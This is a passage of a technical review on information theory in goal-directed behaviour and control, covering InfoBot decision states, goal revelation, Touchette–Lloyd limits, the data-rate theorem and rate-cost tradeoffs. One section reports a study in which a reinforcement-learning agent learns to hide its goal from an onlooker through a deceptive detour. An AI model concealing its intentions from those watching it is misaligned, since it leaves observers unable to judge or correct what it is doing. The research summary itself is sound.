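Both explanations predict subgoals at doorways, so finding them there favors neither. Van Dijk mentions evidence that people forget things when they walk through a door, which fits the peak in discarded goal information, but forgetting would also make sense for someone who plans one room at a time. A building with a single permanent target would be more informative. Relevant goal information is zero everywhere, so there are no transition points, but planning from door to door could still save work. Crossing points in open rooms provide the opposite test, since they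 require new goal information but don't divide the map into parts that are easier to plan separately.

The two explanations are compatible, and van Dijk suggests studying the pressures for parsimony and fast learning together. The thesis leaves open how many layers or subgoals an agent should have. Minimizing information can't determine that number unless the calculation also penalizes memory and communication between layers.

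## Trained navigators that consult their goal only when needed

Van Dijk's calculations require a complete map, which an agent doesn't have if it sees only a few cells at a time in a maze it has never met. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, replaced the calculation with a neural network that learns by trial and error. The network earns a reward r for reaching targets and pays for the goal information it uses:

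maximize E[r] − w I(G;A|S)

Here w is the penalty per unit of information, so a large w corresponds to a small β. The state S is what the agent has seen so far, and the goal G is the target's position relative to the agent.

### A noisy channel from goal to action

Computing I(G;A|S) exactly would require averaging the policy over all possible goals at every step. Goyal and colleagues avoid this by splitting the network into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder receives the state and the goal and produces a noisy signal, Z. The decoder receives the state and Z and chooses the action. The goal can influence the action only through Z, so the action can't carry more goal information than Z does.

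The default for the signal is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever the state or goal. At each step, the agent pays w times the divergence

D(p(z|s,g) ‖ q(z))

where p is the encoder's distribution and q is the default. On average, this divergence is an upper bound on the goal information in the signal.

Suppose the encoder also produces bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on −2 for "left" and on 2 for "right". The decoder can tell them apart 98% of the time. The divergence from the default curve is half the square of the mean, so it is 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, for each signal, even though a choice between two directions carries at most 1 bit. Where the goal makes no difference, the encoder can produce the default curve, so the decoder receives only noise and the divergence is zero.

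Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a maze and a target at random.
2. Let the agent move through the maze. At each step, draw a signal from the encoder's distribution and let the decoder choose an action.
3. Subtract w times the divergence from the reward for that step.
4. Make actions more likely if a high net reward followed them, and adjust the encoder to lower the divergence in the states the agent visited.

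Like the walker that looked ahead, the agent also learns to head for places where it will need less goal information, because the net reward includes later penalties for using it.

After training, the states with high divergence are the decision states, where the agent departs from its habits because of its goal. Goyal and colleagues used them to guide exploration in new mazes. They froze the encoder, discarded the decoder and trained a new policy that received a bonus in each state:

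bonus = w D(p(z|s,g) ‖ q(z)) / √c(s)

where c(s) is the number of visits to the state so far. By the fourth visit, the bonus has fallen by half. The idea is that routes to different targets separate at decision states, so an agent that seeks them out will try more branches of the maze.

### Success rates and a retest

Goyal and colleagues used two main kinds of maze. In one, the rooms form a chain, and the agent starts in the first room and has to reach a target in the last. It sees an area of 3 by 3 cells. In the other, nine rooms form a square, and the agent has to find an object in one of the outer rooms. It sees 7 by 7 cells. In both mazes, the agent receives a reward only when it succeeds.

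After training on chains of two rooms, the InfoBot agent solved nearly all chains of ten small rooms, while an ordinary network that received the goal directly solved fewer than half. In the nine-room mazes, agents were trained on the smallest rooms and tested on larger ones. InfoBot found the object 81% of the time in medium-sized rooms and 61% in large ones, compared with 56% and 36% for the ordinary network. With w set to zero, the InfoBot architecture found it only 44% and 24% of the time, so the gain came from the penalty on information. The agent had learned habits that work for many targets, such as following walls along the chain and walking straight from door to door in the nine rooms.

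Later results were less favorable. When Goyal, Bengio and colleagues reran InfoBot on the nine-room mazes (*The Variational Bandwidth Bottleneck*, 2020), it succeeded 46% and 22% of the time, about as often as an ordinary goal-conditioned network (40% and 24%).

The exploration bonus also looked weaker in a retest by Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019). In *IR-VIC*, they rebuilt InfoBot, whose code was not public, and trained every method about ten times longer. The table gives success rates on chains of rooms.

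| Exploration bonus | Five small rooms, Goyal and colleagues | Five small rooms, Modhe and colleagues | Six large rooms, Modhe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoBot's decision states | 85% | 79.1% | 90.9% |
| Decision states found without given goals | – | 99.4% | 92.9% |
| Visit counts alone | 0% | 99.7% | 86.8% |
| Untrained random encoder | – | 98.8% | 79.5% |

With enough training, an agent can explore small rooms just by preferring places it has rarely visited. Learned decision states help only in the large rooms, where InfoBot leads visit counts by 4 points. The standard errors are 1.2 and 2.2, so this lead may be due to chance. A hand-designed bonus for corners and doorways scored 85.9%, no better than visit counts.

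### Decision states without given goals

The second row of the table comes from Modhe and colleagues' own method, in which the agent makes up its goals. At the start of each run, it draws a label L at random and then acts for 30 steps. Another network tries to guess the label from the agent's final position. The agent maximizes

I(L;S_final) − w Σₜ I(L;Aₜ|Sₜ)

The first term is large if the agent can reliably reach many different places, an ability called empowerment. The second term penalizes the agent for consulting the label along the way. Modhe and colleagues prove that the sum in the second term is always at least as large as the first term. For example, an agent that goes to a different one of eight places for each of eight equally likely labels must use at least 3 bits of label information over the journey. The penalty discourages the agent from using more label information than it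 needs, and the states where its use remains high are the decision states.

### Deciding whether to look

InfoBot's encoder receives the goal at every step, even when the signal it sends carries no information about the goal. This saves no effort if obtaining the information takes work, such as running a planning program or asking another agent. In 2020, Goyal and colleagues therefore added a network that takes only the state as input and sets the probability that the agent reads the goal in full. When the agent does not read it, the decoder receives a random draw from the default distribution.

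This agent read the goal on only 20% of steps in a navigation task. It succeeded 64% and 52% of the time in the nine-room mazes, much more often than the rerun of InfoBot. When the agent was penalized for using a planner's output, 72% of its requests came near junctions and 28% in hallways. Such an agent must judge from its surroundings alone whether the goal might matter, so it could walk past a target in the middle of an ordinary hallway.

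The study also measured an average divergence of 3.92 bits for the new agent and 4.45 bits for InfoBot in the navigation task. An agent in these mazes chooses among seven actions, so each choice can carry at most 2.8 bits. Much of the measured information therefore never reached the agents' actions, and the divergence is better for comparing states than for counting the bits a task requires.

### Whether decision states belong to the maze or to the training

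A decision state could be a feature of the maze, like a junction, or a product of the agent's training. If it depended only on the maze, it would stay in the same place when the penalty for using information, the default policy or the set of goals changed.

The penalty on information affects which junctions show up as decision states. Suppose two junctions each have two equally likely correct turns. A wrong turn adds ten steps at the first junction and one step at the second. With a penalty of 5 steps per nat, the formula for a single decision gives 0.47 bits at the first junction and less than 0.01 at the second, so only the first would show up as a decision state. With a tenth of that penalty, the formula gives 1 bit and 0.47 bits. In experiments by Modhe and colleagues, the maps had distinct peaks with w = 0.001, but with w = 1, the agent sometimes learned nothing, and the label information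 was zero everywhere. Exploration was best with w = 0.01. For InfoBot, Goyal and colleagues tried five penalties in each grid world and reported the one that improved results most.

The default policy determines which information the agent is penalized for using. In *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) trained a default policy alongside the agent but hid part of the agent's input from the default policy. In one task, a simulated four-legged body had to reach a series of targets. The default policy received information about the body, such as joint angles, but not about the targets, so it learned how to walk in general. The agent's divergence from the default policy was low between targets and rose sharply near each one, where the body had to stop and turn toward the next.

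This sped up learning for complex bodies rewarded only when they reached a target, but had little effect with simple bodies or frequent rewards. Hiding too little information from the default can make the method ineffective, because a default that sees everything can copy the agent, leaving no divergence between the two.

The divergence depends on what information the default policy receives. If an agent reaches a corner in a corridor and every target lies around it, a default that lacks only the goal can still use the position of the walls, so it turns too, and the divergence is zero. A default that receives only the body's posture might turn on one step in twenty, so the divergence would be 4.3 bits when the agent is certain to turn. Peaks in this second divergence mix information about the goal with information about the maze.

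InfoBot's default signal also does not depend on the maze. During training, the agent gains nothing by sending information about its surroundings through the signal, because the decoder already receives that information. But in a new maze, the frozen encoder might produce a high divergence from the default just because a view is unfamiliar.

The set of goals matters too, since a junction requires no goal information if every target lies on the same side. In InfoBot's chains of rooms, the target is always in the last room and there is only one way to get there, so an agent with a map would hardly need the target's position before that room. But the InfoBot agent sees only nine cells, and the direction of the target is a clue to where the next door might be. Some of its decision states may therefore be places where it can't see the way, rather than places where different targets require different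 routes.

The most direct evidence comes from Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*. They trained policies on recorded behavior, using a later state from the same recording as the goal for each action. They prove that if the recorded behavior depends only on the current state, I(G;A|S) never rises as the goal is taken from further in the future. It falls when different first moves lead to the same later state.

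Suppose a robot arm has to move three blocks, and the recordings contain every order equally often. If the goal is the arrangement after one block has moved, it reveals which block to pick up first, or 1.58 bits of information. The arrangement after two blocks have moved reveals only 0.58 bits about the first move, and the final arrangement reveals nothing about it.

Zhou and colleagues separated the effect of training from the difficulty of the task by testing their policies with a perfect planner that always supplied nearby subgoals. Policies that imitated the recordings did much worse on the same test if they had trained on distant goals. Performance fell less for policies trained by reinforcement learning. In both cases, training on distant goals made actions less sensitive to small changes in the goal, even when the goal was close. Mixing in unrelated goals also reduced this sensitivity.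 Sensitivity is a local measure and doesn't estimate information in bits, but it shows that the goals a policy trains on affect how much it depends on its goal.

Low goal information at a junction can mean that the goal is irrelevant there or that the network never learned to use it. Zhou and colleagues' results support the second explanation for their policies. They trained one policy on nearby goals, then trained the long-range policy to match how strongly the first policy's actions responded to the state. The long-range policy became more sensitive to its goal, and its success rate on a three-cube task rose from 4% to 30%.

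A network can also lose goal information by keeping the wrong part of it. If one target is five steps to the left and another five steps to the right, both have the same value V but require opposite actions. A network that remembers only how valuable its situation is can't choose between them. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) gives a lower bound on what is missing:

I(G;A|S,V) ≥ 2 × variance (in nats)

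The bound uses the variance of an action's probability across goals with the same value, averaged over states and values. Here the probability of going left is 1 for one target and 0 for the other. If the targets are equally likely, the variance is ¼ and the bound is 0.72 bits, below the true value of 1 bit.

### What behavior reveals about a goal

Modhe and colleagues' inequality also implies that an onlooker who watches the whole journey can't learn more about the goal than the total goal information the agent uses along the way. So if an agent uses little goal information, its goal is also hard to infer from its behavior.

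Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained agents to do this on purpose. The reward is in the top left or top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid. Alice knows which, but Bob has to work it out by watching her. Alice trains alone, without a model of Bob, and receives either a bonus or a penalty for I(G;A|S). The penalty is the same as InfoBot's.

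With the bonus, Alice moves sideways first and reveals the goal at once, while with the penalty, Alice goes up as far as possible before turning. From the middle of the bottom row, both routes take six steps and eventually reveal the full bit, but the penalty route reveals nothing until the fifth step. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice was hiding it.

In a second game, Alice could take a key that opened only the correct door, or hide the goal by going out of the way for a master key that opened both doors. When Alice had no reason to hide the goal, Bob reached the door first or at the same time in nearly every game. Under the penalty, Alice learned to fetch the master key in only about half of the training runs, and Bob then arrived first or tied in far fewer than half of the games. Alice learned this deceptive strategy without ever having met an opponent.

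An onlooker may see only where an agent goes, not what it does. Strouse and colleagues also trained Alice on I(G;S), the information in the states alone, and got similar routes because moves on this grid never fail. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, study the information in the whole sequence of states, which they call goal revelation. They group together all goals that lead to the same behavior in every situation the agent could reach. If C is the group that contains the current goal, then

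I(G;trajectory) = H(C) − H(C|trajectory)

Revelation therefore cannot exceed H(C), the entropy of the behaviors. If a hundred equally likely goals produce only two behaviors, an onlooker can learn at most 1 bit about the goal, although naming it would take 6.6 bits. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) gives a small example with three equally likely goals and two actions that lead to different places. The agent's destination can reveal at most 0.92 bits about the goal, because two of the goals have to share an action.

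Noise in outcomes can hide more about a goal than shared behavior does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random one-step choices with five goals and eight actions, where identifying the goal would take 2.32 bits. The outcomes provided 0.50 bits on average. Noise in the outcomes hid 1.69 bits, and only 0.14 were lost because different goals led to the same action.

Revelation can be high even when the agent fails to achieve its goal. In one example, a person who pursues one of two goals achieves it 90% of the time, and the outcomes reveal 0.9 bits about which goal it was. If someone swaps the controls so that pursuing each goal brings about the other, the outcomes still reveal 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds.

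## Controllers that see the world through a limited channel

The figures for InfoBot and its successors describe particular networks, which may use more information than their tasks require. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to keep systems in a desired state, provides limits that hold for every controller. These limits are based on comparing a controller that observes its system (closed-loop control) with a blind policy, whose actions do not depend on any observation (open-loop control). A sprinkler that runs on a timer without checking the soil follows a blind policy.

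### How much feedback can add

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, treat control as the reduction of uncertainty. A system starts in state S, the controller takes action A, and the system ends up in state S′. If it ends up in the same place wherever it started, its entropy has fallen to zero. Touchette and Lloyd prove that

H(S) − H(S′) ≤ B + I(S;A)

where B is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. Each bit of information used can therefore add at most one bit to the best blind reduction.

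Suppose a light is on or off with equal probability, and a controller that wants it on can either flip its switch or do nothing. If the controller can't see the light, neither action reduces the uncertainty about whether the light ends up on, so B = 0. If it can see the light, it flips the switch only when the light is off. The light then always ends up on, so its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, and the controller's actions carry 1 bit of information about the light's initial state. If the sensor misreads the light one time in ten, the entropy reduction and the information used are both 0.53 bits.

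A controller can also waste information. If the light starts out on nine times in ten and the controller still acts on the same sensor's readings, it uses 0.21 bits, but the light ends up on nine times in ten, just as it would without the controller.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a short proof. Consider only the occasions when the controller takes one particular action, a. On those occasions the starting states follow the distribution p(s|a). A blind controller that always took action a would get the same results if the system started from that distribution, so the reduction can't exceed B. Averaging over all actions gives

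H(S|A) − H(S′|A) ≤ B

Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does, so H(S′) can replace H(S′|A). Adding I(S;A) = H(S) − H(S|A) to both sides gives the theorem.

Whether a controller reaches the limit depends on how it uses its information. Suppose a room's temperature deviates from its target along a bell curve, and the thermometer's error is typically as large as the deviation. Each reading then carries half a bit of information about the deviation. A controller that corrects for the full reading leaves the room as far off as before, because it replaces the deviation with the thermometer's error. A controller that corrects for half the reading halves the variance of the deviation, which lowers the entropy by half a bit and so reaches the limit.

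### The blind policy's choice of start

In the theorem, the blind policy can start from whatever distribution is best for it, even if the real controller faces a different one. The theorem would be false without this advantage.

For example, suppose a lock has 32 possible settings. Entering the current setting resets the lock to zero, and entering anything else scrambles it to one of the 31 nonzero settings at random. The current setting is one of two, with equal probability. A controller that sees which one it is uses 1 bit and always resets the lock, reducing the entropy from 1 bit to 0. A blind controller has to guess, and half the time it scrambles the lock, so the entropy rises to 3.48 bits. From the same starting distribution, 1 bit of information therefore makes a difference of 3.48 bits in the final entropy. The theorem still holds because the blind policy it uses for comparison may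 start from a known setting. That policy has no entropy to remove and adds none, so B = 0, and 1 bit of information allows a reduction of 1 bit.

This choice of start makes the same approach useless for reward. A controller's expected gain in reward is an average over pairs of states and actions, so at least one pair must gain at least the average. A blind policy that may start in that state and always take that action does at least as well as the controller, however much the controller sees. The resulting theorem would be true, but no gain in reward could show that a controller had used information. Entropy avoids this problem because a system that starts in a single known state has no entropy to lose.

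### A 50-bit password that opens a million-bit channel

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can unlock, and first conjectured that the answer was one. In this version of the problem, the controller receives a randomly chosen goal, makes an observation and acts. The bits of optimization are the maximum number of bits an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. They measure how many different outcomes the controller can bring about at will.

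A password-protected channel is a counterexample. Suppose a channel passes on a million-bit message if it comes with the right 50-bit password, which is chosen at random, and otherwise outputs zero. A controller that has to guess the password succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so on average it controls about a billionth of a bit. A controller that has observed the 50 bits of the password controls a million bits.

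This does not contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, because Wentworth counts the outcomes a controller can choose among, while the theorem is about how much uncertainty about the system the controller removes. A controller that can write any message into a blank million-bit memory has a million bits of choice but doesn't reduce the memory's entropy. If it can only erase a million-bit memory full of random bits, it removes a million bits of entropy but has no choice about what the memory will contain.

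The blind baselines also differ. Suppose the password protects a memory of a million random bits, and a controller that has the password erases them. The entropy falls by a million bits, although the controller's actions carry only 50 bits about the state. But the theorem's blind policy can start with a known password, so B is also a million bits, and the limit is 1,000,050 bits. Wentworth's blind controller has to deal with the real, unknown password and almost always fails, which is why the gain in the counterexample is so large.

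*one bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, a reply to Wentworth, examines whether such locks depend on destroying information, which the laws of physics do not allow at the smallest scale. It models the world as a tape of N bits that changes by reversible rules. One possible rule compares two bits and, if they match, swaps one long block of bits with another. A single observed bit can control a block of any length this way, so reversibility does not limit how much optimization one observed bit can unlock.

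However, the controller also has to know the rule. Listing the swaps one at a time takes four addresses for every bit the rule moves, and each address is log₂ N bits long. On a tape of 17 million bits, the list for a rule that swaps a million bits is about 96 million bits long. But the rule is so regular that a short loop can express it in about 116 bits. A controller can therefore have a large effect with little knowledge, but only if its world already contains a lock.

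### From low entropy to a chosen target

Low entropy is a poor description of most goals because it doesn't specify which state the system should end up in. Suppose the controller can also unplug the light. Unplugging it removes all uncertainty without any observation, so B rises to 1 bit. The theorem then doesn't rule out a controller that always gets the light on without using any information, even though no blind policy can get it on more than half the time.

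A version of the theorem for targets deals with this. Let T be the distribution of outcomes the controller is aiming for, and let p be the distribution it produces from a given state. The miss is D(T‖p), averaged over states. For a goal that must always be met, this is the average of log₂(1/chance of success). Now compare the controller with a blind copy, which takes each action equally often but ignores the state. Let p₀ be the distribution of outcomes the copy produces. Then

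miss of blind copy − miss of controller ≤ I(S;A) + C

where C is a correction term:

C = average of Σ [T(y) − p(y)] log₂ [p(y)/p₀(y)]

The sum runs over all outcomes y. To see why this holds, we can write the difference between the two misses as the average of Σ T(y) log₂ [p(y)/p₀(y)] and split T into p and T − p. The p term gives the average of D(p‖p₀), which can't exceed I(S;A) because two policies can't differ more in their outcomes than in their actions. The T − p term gives the correction.

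When a controller hits its target exactly, the miss and the correction are both zero, so it must use at least as many bits as the best blind policy misses by. In the light example, the best blind policy succeeds half the time and misses by 1 bit. A controller that always gets the light on therefore needs at least 1 bit, whether or not it can unplug the light.

The correction matters when the controller sometimes fails. With the sensor that misreads one time in ten, the controller misses by 0.15 bits, 0.85 bits less than its blind copy. It uses only 0.53 bits of information, and the correction accounts for the remaining 0.32 bits of the difference.

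In this version, the blind policy must start where the controller starts. Suppose the goal is to deliver a particular message through the password-protected channel. A blind policy has to guess the password, so it succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, a shortfall of 50 bits on a log₂ scale. A controller that knows the password uses 50 bits and always succeeds. The 50 observed bits therefore raise the log-probability of success by exactly 50 bits, however long the message is.

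### The data-rate theorem

Some systems become more uncertain whatever a blind controller does. Touchette and Lloyd studied one of these, the logistic map, in which each number determines the next by the rule

next x = r x (1 − x)

At r = 3.78, the sequence is chaotic, and small differences grow by about half at each step, which adds 0.59 bits of uncertainty. The controller could make small changes to r to keep x near a point it would otherwise leave. The theorem implies that the controller must take in at least 0.59 bits per step to keep the uncertainty constant. To keep x within a given window, its sensor must therefore be accurate to about two-thirds of the window's width. In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, the controller came close to this limit when its sensor rounded readings to a grid, but did clearly worse when the sensor had bell-curve noise.

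The data-rate theorem gives a similar limit for linear systems, in which deviations from the target grow in proportion to their size. Let

next s = k s + a + disturbance

where s is the deviation, a is the controller's action and k is the growth factor. When k is greater than 1, the controller can keep s bounded only if it receives more than log₂ k bits per step. When k = 4, that is 2 bits.

The reason is simple to see if the disturbances are bounded. Suppose the controller knows only that the deviation lies in a window of width w. A message of r bits can tell it which of 2ʳ equal slices contains the deviation. The controller cancels the middle of that slice, and the remaining uncertainty, w/2ʳ, grows fourfold before the next message. If the disturbances span a width d,

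next w = 4w/2ʳ + d

With 1 bit per step, the window at least doubles each time. With 2 bits, it grows by d each time, but with 3 bits, it settles at a width of 2d.

In *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control*, Kostina and Hassibi (2016) trace how researchers extended this result. In a system with several dimensions, the number of bits required per step is the sum of log₂ of all growth factors greater than 1. A system with factors of 4, 2 and ½ requires 2 + 1 = 3 bits. The controller needs no information about directions in which deviations shrink on their own.

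The same limit applies when disturbances have no maximum size, if the aim is to keep the average squared deviation bounded. A controller that always divides the same range into the same slices will fail, because a disturbance will eventually carry the system far outside that range. A controller therefore has to widen the slices when the system is far from its target and narrow them as it returns.

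For nonlinear systems, the information required depends on what stability means. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reports that holding such a system at an equilibrium point requires the same sum, computed from how small deviations grow near that point. It adds that returning the system to that point from any state is a fundamentally different problem, whereas in linear systems similar methods handle both.

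When a channel is noisy, delay also matters. Shannon's capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry messages with as few errors as desired, if the receiver can wait. A controller can't wait, because an uncorrected error keeps growing. With k = 4, it grows about a million times larger in ten steps. To keep the average squared deviation bounded, the chance that an error remains uncorrected for d steps has to fall faster than 1/16ᵈ.

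*The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* therefore measures a channel by how quickly it can correct past errors. An ordinary capacity of at least log₂ k is still necessary but may not be enough. If the channel can't send any message with complete certainty, the probability of a large deviation can't fall faster than a power of its size, however good the controller is.

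### The least information for a stated cost

The data-rate theorem concerns only whether deviations stay bounded. Linear-quadratic control also considers their size, using a cost that adds up squared deviations and often squared control effort. The corresponding trade-off curve gives the least information needed to achieve a given cost, with lower cost taking the place of higher value.

In the simplest case, the disturbances follow a bell curve with variance σ², and the cost c is the average squared deviation. If the controller's estimate of the deviation has an error variance of e, the system multiplies this by k² before the next step and adds a new disturbance, so c = k²e + σ². Reducing the variance from c to e takes ½ log₂(c/e) bits. Putting the two together gives the formula that Kostina and Hassibi report:

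least information per step = log₂ k + ½ log₂ [c/(c − σ²)]

With k = 4 and σ² = 1, the results are:

| Average squared deviation | Least information per step |
|---|---|
| Unlimited but bounded | Just over 2 bits |
| 10 | 2.08 bits |
| 2 | 2.50 bits |
| 1.1 | 3.73 bits |
| 1.01 | 5.33 bits |
| 1 | No finite number |

The controller needs the first 2 bits to keep the system stable, and the rest improve performance. Even perfect observation can't bring the cost below 1, because the controller can't foresee the next disturbance. By contrast, a system that halves its deviations at each step has a cost of 1.33 without control, and the formula gives zero bits at that cost.

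The formula measures directed information, the flow from states to actions that Tanaka and colleagues penalized in the maze. For systems with several dimensions, *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (Tanaka, Mohajerin Esfahani and Mitter, 2015) shows how to compute the minimum efficiently and describes the best controller. A sensor takes a deliberately noisy reading, a filter combines it with earlier readings to estimate the state, and the controller acts as if the estimate were exact. The calculation determines which aspects of the state to measure and how precisely.

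Hibbard, Tanaka and Topcu (2021), in *Simultaneous Perception-Action Design via Invariant Finite Belief Sets*, study how an agent should choose both what to observe and how to act in tasks with a finite set of states. They cite a finding that perception takes more than 94% of computing time in autonomous driving. Their agent chooses what to observe based on what it already believes, and is penalized for the directed information from states to observations. An exact solution would have to cover every possible belief, so they restrict the agent to a finite set of beliefs and design its observations so that its beliefs stay in that set.

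Whether a real link can operate with so few bits is a separate matter, because Shannon's theorems rely on long sequences and a controller needs each message before the next step. Atay, Chandrasekaran and Kostina (2026), in *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control*, prove bounds for control systems in general, including nonlinear ones. If F is the least directed information per step for a given cost, the fewest bits per step that a link must carry, R, satisfies

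F ≤ R ≤ F + log₂(F + 3.4) + 2 + 1/n

where n is the number of steps. Over a long run, this puts R between 100 and 109 bits when F is 100, but only between 2.5 and 7.1 when F is 2.5. The formula is therefore a good guide to the size of the link only when the task needs many bits. The upper bound also relies on codes that Atay and colleagues prove to exist but do not build. For linear systems, Kostina and Hassibi describe a simple code that sends only the difference between the predicted and actual state. In their example, it stays within about 0.7 bits of the minimum, and the gap disappears as the target cost approaches its lowest possible value.

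F can be hard to compute because it covers the controller's whole future. *Single-Letterization of Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Static Time-Invariant Control (STIC) Systems* (2026) reduces the problem to a single representative step for a class of systems whose rules don't change over time.

### Inferring bits from results

These theorems can be used to infer the minimum information reaching a controller's actions from its results, without examining the controller itself. Suppose a machine's deviations grow fourfold at each step if uncorrected, and its disturbances have a variance of 1. If the average squared deviation stays at 2, then at least 2.5 bits per step must be reaching the controller's actions, whether the controller is a person, a circuit or a neural network.

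The inference depends on knowing how deviations would have changed without the information. If they would only have doubled, the minimum falls to 1.5 bits. If they would have shrunk on their own, the same result may require no information.

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem also gives only a minimum, which may be far below the amount of information the controller uses. For example, a lock might have a five-digit binary code that resets to zero only when someone enters it correctly. A controller sees the first four digits and always guesses that the last is 1. It uses 4 bits and reduces the entropy of the code from 5 bits to 2.83. A blind policy can remove up to 1 bit, so the theorem shows only that the controller uses at least 1.17 bits. An experimenter can raise this minimum by testing only codes that end in 1. The controller then always succeeds and removes 4 bits, which shows that it uses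 at least 3.

The size of an achievement also doesn't show how much information it required. Someone who sees a million-bit message arrive through the protected channel can infer that the sender probably knew the 50-bit password, but not that the sender observed a million bits.

Using a lot of information doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose a controller observes the fourfold system perfectly but corrects as if deviations only tripled. Each correction leaves the original deviation in place, and the new disturbance adds to it, so the average squared deviation grows without limit. A controller with the right growth factor could keep it at 2 with 2.5 bits per step.

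## The information a policy holds before the agent acts

A controller that limits fourfold growth using 2.5 bits per step also needs the information that the growth is fourfold. That information is built into its design before it takes its first reading, and the 2.5 bits do not include it.

Suppose a maze has ten junctions in a row, each with two exits, and a coin toss decided which exit leads onward at each junction. One walker has memorized the ten correct turns, so its policy holds 10 bits about the maze. Its moves never fail, so it can walk with its eyes shut by counting junctions. Another walker has never seen the maze but follows an arrow painted at each junction. The rule "follow the arrow" works in any such maze and holds no information about this one, so the walker must sense 1 bit at each junction, or 10 bits in all.

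Sensed information is about things that vary while the agent acts, such as its position, whereas stored information is about things that vary from one world to another. Within a single maze, the memorized route never changes, so its mutual information with the maze is zero. To measure the information in the route, we have to consider which other mazes the walker might have faced and which routes it would have learned in them. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem doesn't count stored information, because its blind policy is already the best one for the system.

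### Twenty bits for a random world

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much an optimal policy reveals about a world drawn at random. The world has n states and m actions. For each state and action, it has a list of probabilities for the next state, and all possible lists are equally likely. The agent sees the state exactly, has no memory, and always takes the same action in the same state. Its reward depends only on the state it is in, and at least two states have different rewards. The agent may maximize its discounted reward, its average reward in the long run, or its total over a fixed number of steps. In each case,

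I(X;Π) = n log₂ m

where X is the world and Π is the policy that is optimal in it.

With 10 states and 4 actions, knowing the optimal policy provides 10 × 2 = 20 bits of information about the world. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible policies, and each is optimal in an equal share of worlds. Someone who learns which policy is optimal can therefore rule out all but about one world in a million. Much remains unknown, since a complete description of such a world takes 360 independent probabilities.

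The first of the proof's two parts shows that the shares are equal. Take two policies that differ only in state 3, where one goes left and the other goes right. For every world in which the first policy is best, swapping the effects of left and right in state 3 gives a twin world in which the second is best. Each world is as likely as its twin, so the two policies are best equally often. Swapping actions in several states extends the argument to any pair of policies.

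The second part shows that ties almost never happen. Two policies earn exactly the same reward only if the transition probabilities satisfy a particular equation. The worlds that satisfy it take up no volume in the space of all worlds, just as a line takes up no area on a page.

A table that lists one of four actions for each of ten states also takes 20 bits. In a random world, knowing some entries doesn't help predict the rest. Even the policy "take action 1 in every state" is the best one in only about one world in a million, so it holds 20 bits about the world, although an agent that follows it uses no information about its current state.

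### How the distribution of worlds changes the result

Harwood and colleagues prove the same result for any distribution over worlds that stays the same when the actions are relabeled separately in each state, so the worlds don't have to be equally likely. For other distributions, the amount of information is the entropy of the optimal policy, which is at most n log₂ m. For example, if action 1 is the best action in each state with probability 90%, independently of the other states, and the other three actions share the remaining 10% equally, the optimal policy holds only 6.3 bits.

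Regularities can further reduce the information a policy holds, often by a lot. Suppose a robot knows the map and its target but not which of its four buttons moves it north, south, east or west. If the buttons work the same way everywhere, there are 24 possible wirings, so the policy holds at most 4.6 bits about the wiring, regardless of the map's size.

Familiar mazes are also very unlike the theorem's random worlds, where every action has some chance of leading to every state. Any maze with an impossible move has zero probability under the uniform distribution. In such a maze, two routes may tie, and an agent may never enter some cells, so its policy doesn't have to be right everywhere.

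Like the first definition of relevant information, the theorem counts the choice between two policies in full, even if one earns only a billionth of the possible reward more than the other. Harwood and colleagues leave near-optimal policies to future work.

An informal companion piece, *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, is about whether successful behavior requires a model of the world. It gives the example of a mouse that always chews through yellow boxes and ignores blue ones. Someone who knows that the mouse always finds the cheese can infer that the cheese is in the yellow boxes. That information must exist somewhere inside the mouse, but it could be a simple habit rather than a model the mouse uses to make predictions. The piece contrasts this with a theorem by Richens and colleagues about agents that can achieve a wide range of goals. An observer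 can estimate every transition probability from such an agent's choices, but can learn much less from an agent that is optimal for one reward function.

### The bit-equivalent of a reward level

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, measure how much information about an unknown environment each level of reward requires. They study bandits, which are tasks like choosing among slot machines with unknown average payouts. If θ stands for everything unknown about the environment, the bit-equivalent of an expected reward ρ is

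B(ρ) = min I(θ;A), subject to E[reward of A] ≥ ρ

This is the formula for relevant information with the unknown environment in place of the current state.

The simplest case is a bandit with N actions, where the bit-equivalent of any reward level is at most log₂ N bits. Suppose there are two machines, each paying a fixed amount drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. An agent that knows nothing about them earns 0.5 on average. One that always picks the better machine earns 0.667, which requires 1 bit. With β = 10, the formula for a single decision gives an average of 0.654 for 0.60 bits, which achieves 92% of the possible gain over 0.5.

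Learning can supply far more information than the choice requires. A single try shows exactly what a machine pays, and this payout is a real number containing infinitely many bits. But at most 1 bit of that information can affect which machine the agent picks.

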